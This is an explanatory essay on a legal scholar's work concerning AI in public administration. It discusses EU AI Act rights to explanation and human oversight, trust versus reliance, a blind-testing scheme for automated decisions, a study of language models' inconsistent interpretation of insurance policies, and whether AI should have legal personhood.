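Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decisions are not fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The text, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, entitles that person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Explaining the main elements is close to what Slosser and his co-authors want,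 but explaining the system's role goes beyond it, since they think that recipients need not know whether a human or a program wrote the draft. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so Article 86 would probably cover a program that drafted Parent A's refusal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed parts of it. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 86 falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before that later date. Until then, Parent A's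 safest argument is the one in *What's in the Box?*, that Danish law already requires the municipality to give its reasons.

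## What does he say about trust, language models and the legal standing of AI?

A person can get proper reasons from an authority and still not trust it. Slosser addressed this problem in *Trustworthy AI*, an article he published in October 2023 with Olsen and Birgit Aasa, a lawyer-linguist at the European Parliament who was writing in a personal capacity. The article argues that, strictly speaking, people cannot trust a machine, only the institution that uses it. Slosser is the first author, so it is probably a better guide to his own thinking than *What's in the Box?*.

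The three authors favour ADM partly for the sake of equality. Caseworkers in different offices apply the same law to similar cases without knowing how their colleagues have decided, so results vary, and a program could make them more uniform. But they think the EU promised "trustworthy AI" in its AI Act, then still a draft, without working out what trust requires.

### From manual to automated decisions

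The article places decisions on a spectrum from manual to automated. Near the manual end, a caseworker uses a spell-checker or a form that fills in some details automatically. Templates with ready-made text are further along, followed by online systems that add up an applicant's points for a visa. Machine-learning systems that recommend an outcome are near the automated end. Purely manual and purely automated decisions are both rare. Even a fully automated planning office needs a homeowner to apply for permission to build a garage.

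A second scale runs from strict rules to discretion, which gives four kinds of administration:

| | Mostly manual | Mostly automatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Discretionary** | Welfare offices that look at a person's social needs | Machine learning that finds patterns in past decisions, and language models that draft new ones |
| **Rule-bound** | Traditional box-ticking bureaucracy | Simple programs that answer as soon as someone fills in a form |

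The second scale matters because a human decision may involve no judgment at all. Slosser and colleagues compare some casework to a factory job in which a worker pulls a lever whenever a bell rings. A caseworker who goes through a checklist may have about as little discretion, so replacing a program with her would not give the applicant a more thoughtful hearing.

Whether machine learning belongs at the discretionary end is more debatable. Even if nobody can state the rule such a program follows, its output does not necessarily depend on a person's circumstances and might depend instead on something like the punctuation in the case notes.

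### Trust and reliance

The article's account of trust comes largely from two philosophers. For Katherine Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. Richard Holton adds that people who trust are ready to feel betrayed. Someone who relies on a clock may be annoyed when it stops, but the clock has not betrayed them. Machines cannot take on commitments or responsibility, so Slosser and colleagues call talk of trustworthy machines "a definitional non-starter".

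A citizen can, however, trust a municipality to decide her claim. The municipality has duties, people act on its behalf, and she can see at least some of the controls on its work. Slosser and his co-authors therefore prefer to speak of the "trustworthy use of AI". The program still has to be reliable, because a municipality that uses an unreliable one will lose trust.

This is partly a dispute about words, since the Act's drafters could have written "reliable" instead of "trustworthy" and kept every requirement. The article also cites the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defines trust as a judgment of how likely another agent is to do something, which is close to what the authors call reliance. But their distinction matters in practice, because if trust applies to the institution, testing the program is not enough. Someone also has to look at how the office uses it and what people can do about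 a wrong decision.

Slosser and his co-authors also do not want caseworkers to trust programs as much as possible. They imagine a law student who gets a chatbot to write her essay. If she believes the chatbot, she may hand in confident nonsense, but if she thinks it is unreliable, she will check its claims and add the missing nuance, which is the work the university wanted from her. They hope caseworkers will treat a program's output with the same care. But the student has a grade at stake, and a caseworker with a long queue may not check even a program she distrusts.

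### The human in the loop

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who reviews the machine's output or can override it. Slosser and colleagues object that this person may accept a wrong recommendation or override a right one. "How would they know when the computer is wrong?" they ask. A reviewer who nearly always defers adds little protection, but the authority gains little from automating if she re-examines everything.

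They also doubt that automation changes responsibility as much as critics suppose. In a fully manual office, the institution is usually responsible for a bad decision, and a caseworker who followed the rules is not personally liable.

The experiments they cite give some reason to worry about override buttons. Reviewing research on how people work with automated systems, Marina Chugunova and Daniela Sele found that people dislike giving up all authority but welcome automated advice when they keep the final say, or feel that they do. An override button could therefore make staff comfortable with a program without improving any decisions. Chugunova and Sele warn that their finding rests on only a few studies.

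The article discusses the draft of Article 14 of the AI Act. In the version that became law in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

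- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

An extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from a distance, generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

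The final text is a little more realistic than the draft, which would have required overseers to "fully understand" the system. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This partly answers the complaint that nobody had said who the human in the loop should be. But neither article sets a standard for how often the overseer should be right. A municipality could probably comply even if its overseer missed most of the program's errors, so the main criticism in *Trustworthy AI* still applies. Benefit offices have until December 2027 to prepare.

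### One application, three tracks

As an alternative, the authors propose cooperative intelligence, their name for institutions designed to combine human and machine decision-makers. They want the design to be based on evidence about how well each performs, alone and together. The proposal has three parallel tracks and is again meant for routine decisions. It needs a large stock of past decisions that the authority considers correct.

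Suppose a homeowner applies to build a garage. Staff first check the facts and hear anyone the garage would affect. The application then goes down one of the tracks:

1. On the algorithmic track, a program drafts the decision from the pattern of past cases.
2. On the manual track, a caseworker drafts it.
3. On the "best in test" track, both draft it and an official chooses blind, as in the administrative Turing test.

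How much the program can decide depends on which of four phases the authority has reached in introducing it. In the first, the authority gives both kinds of draft the same format and style. In the second, a practice phase, the program may offer several drafts and learn which one officials prefer, but the homeowner receives only a decision that a caseworker has written.

Blind testing starts in the third phase. If officials choose the program's draft at least half the time, the authority can consider sending out the program's drafts when they win or tie. In the fourth phase, some of the program's decisions go straight to homeowners without a final check. European data protection law allows this only if national law provides a basis for it, and the authors say the authority should tell people about it.

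All three tracks continue after that. The better the program does in the blind test, the more cases it gets. The manual track supplies the program with fresh human decisions, as the random split did in the earlier proposal. The authors suggest that caseworkers who know this may pay more attention to whether their decisions fit present conditions.

The 50% threshold gives the test a pass mark, which earlier versions lacked, though the authors call it a placeholder until someone runs a trial. It is a sensible definition of being as good as a caseworker on average, but the average could hide serious mistakes. Suppose the planning office gets 10,000 applications a year and sends 1,000 of them down the test track, and the program mishandles a type of case that comes up once in 500 applications. About two such cases a year would reach the test track. The program could lose both comparisons with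 little effect on its score and keep making the same mistake on the algorithmic track.

Adjusting caseloads has a related problem. Each time the program succeeds, caseworkers handle a smaller share of cases, but their work keeps the program up to date. The authors insist on keeping a manual track but set no minimum size for it.

The proposal handles unreliable reviewers much as a factory handles quality control, by carefully inspecting a sample instead of looking quickly at everything. This is a better answer to automation bias than telling reviewers to be aware of it, but it may not produce trust. According to the paper, people trust institutions largely because of controls they can see, and a homeowner cannot see a blind test inside the planning office. To earn trust, the authority would at least have to publish the results.

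### Three kinds of understanding

*Trustworthy AI* came out less than a year after ChatGPT and mentions it mainly as an example and as a way to make drafts look alike. Language models are much more central to Olsen, Slosser and Ravn's *Artificial Intelligence, Humans and the Law*, which Routledge published two years later, in 2025. In their introduction, "AI Agents in Law's Empire", the three editors ask whether language models can take a meaningful part in producing administrative decisions.

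LEXplain's *New publication*, a summary on the University of Bergen's website, outlines their answer. LEXplain is a research project on how public authorities can use AI in legal decisions and still explain them. The summary slips into "we" when it describes the editors' argument, so Olsen or someone close to him probably wrote it. It distinguishes three kinds of understanding, without defining them:

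- *Existential* understanding is presumably the kind a person has through living in the world that the words describe.
- *Functional* understanding seems to mean using language well enough that others can make sense of the result.
- *Situational* understanding is presumably a grasp of what a particular case calls for.

The editors, inspired by Turing's test, argue that language models can generate text that people perceive as legally meaningful, and that an authority can therefore include them in its workflow. But they consider situational understanding essential to legal judgment, and hold that language models lacked it, "at least at present".

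The first half of this argument appears in Slosser's earlier work, where a draft's value depends on its quality and not on who or what wrote it. The second half adds a reason for keeping people involved. In 2019 he and his co-authors worried that a program would fall behind changing practice, which more frequent training might fix. But if programs lack situational understanding, training them on more old decisions may not help. It is less clear how anyone could tell that a program had acquired this understanding. If the editors think a model can write a convincing decision without it, a blind test would not be enough. If they do not think so, it is hard to see what situational understanding adds.

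### How well do language models interpret legal texts?

Some US judges have already asked language models what words mean. In *Snell*, an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots that question. He reasoned that models train on so much everyday writing that they can predict how ordinary people use a word.

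Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this idea on 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a driver's policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages the GPS device in his car. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered each loss as ordinary English speakers would understand it. The models were GPT-4 and 14 smaller or older models with public weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral. They asked each model every question in nine wordings. For example, one asked for a "yes or no" answer, another for "no or yes", and another asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was covered. They compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 per dispute.

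Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the basic yes-or-no question. Across all models, the answer stayed the same in all nine wordings for only nine of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute. One large Llama model changed how often it found for the policyholder by 46 percentage points when the statement it had to agree with was made negative.

These figures understate the consistency of the best model, GPT-4, which gave the same answer in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. Many of the reversals came from convoluted questions, such as whether the model disagreed that someone was *not* covered, which would confuse people too. The Americans answered only one form of the question, so the experiment cannot show how much more consistent they would have been. Still, unanimity was uncommon even without the four most troublesome wordings.

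GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. On the basic question, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policy applied. With a cut-off chosen to fit the human data, it predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one of its worst errors, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of people agreed.

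Purushothama and colleagues presented the paper at a computing conference in June 2026, but the models they tested are much older. GPT-4, for example, dates from 2023. They deliberately left out models trained to reason step by step, and they took each model's first word as its answer, without any reasoning beforehand. The results are good evidence against Newsom's assumption that a huge amount of training text is enough by itself, but weak evidence about the models an authority could buy at the end of 2026.

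The experiment tests something close to functional understanding, since it compares answers with those of ordinary readers. It also reveals a risk that the editors' argument does not remove. A benefits office would probably put every case to its model in one standard wording, so the answers would look consistent even though the choice of wording might have decided many of them. Slosser planned to look for a similar effect in lawyers when he designed COLLAGE. His test track could help detect the effect of wording in a program, provided caseworkers reach their own view before seeing the program's.

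### Should AI have legal personhood?

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Companies, foundations and some ecosystems have it. One reason to grant it is convenience, since dealing with a company that can own a building, sign a contract or pay damages is easier than dealing with each shareholder. The other reason is moral worth, which is why every human being is a legal person.

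Slosser's book approaches the legal standing of AI through the idea of an AI mind. According to the publisher's description, it is unclear what kind of mind AI might be capable of, and so what legal analogy should govern how people attribute intent, responsibility and liability to it. That question bears most directly on moral worth and on laws that depend on intent. It matters less if legal personhood is just a convenience, since companies can own buildings without anyone having to establish that they have minds.

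Three chapters in Routledge's contents list directly address legal personhood for AI. Lars Karlander writes about two ways AI entities might become legal persons. Léonard Van Rompaey and Olsen discuss whether AI systems should have that status at all. Victor Schollaert and Jan De Bruyne consider the question under Belgian law on liability for harm outside a contract. Slosser edited these chapters but did not write them, so their conclusions may not reflect his views.

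In an earlier article, *AI and Legal Personality in Private Law*, Schollaert notes that the European Parliament had suggested legal personality as a way to deal with harm that AI causes. A victim may struggle to prove which developer, owner or user was at fault, and might not have to if the AI system itself were liable. Schollaert thinks many objections to the idea are weaker than they seem and calls it "certainly an option worth considering", though no panacea. It would work only if the system had money or insurance, and the law would have to stop companies from using the system's legal personality to escape their own liability.

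The case for legal personhood is weaker in the public offices Slosser usually writes about. If a program wrongly refuses a benefit, the claimant can already hold a public authority responsible. Making the program a legal person might only let the authority shift the blame to it.

Slosser does not appear to have published a view on whether AI should have legal personhood. *Trustworthy AI* comes closest, saying that machines lack moral character and responsibility, and that "perhaps we are not quite at the intelligence parity point" for treating them as full actors. This counts against granting personhood on grounds of moral worth, at least for the systems of 2023, but leaves open whether the law should grant it for convenience, as it does to companies.

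He does not seem to have set out a position on regulating generative AI either. His joint work criticises the AI Act's methods more than its aims. *Trustworthy AI* calls the Act's ethical approach laudable but objects that it treats humans as a check on dangerous machines and neglects how humans and machines could work together. In the quantum paper, Meckel and colleagues say that the social effects of advanced AI are also quite uncertain, and suggest that their risk simulator could be a model for assessing AI. Both papers favour rules that authorities keep adjusting as evidence comes in, but neither says what those rules should require of a company that releases a language model.
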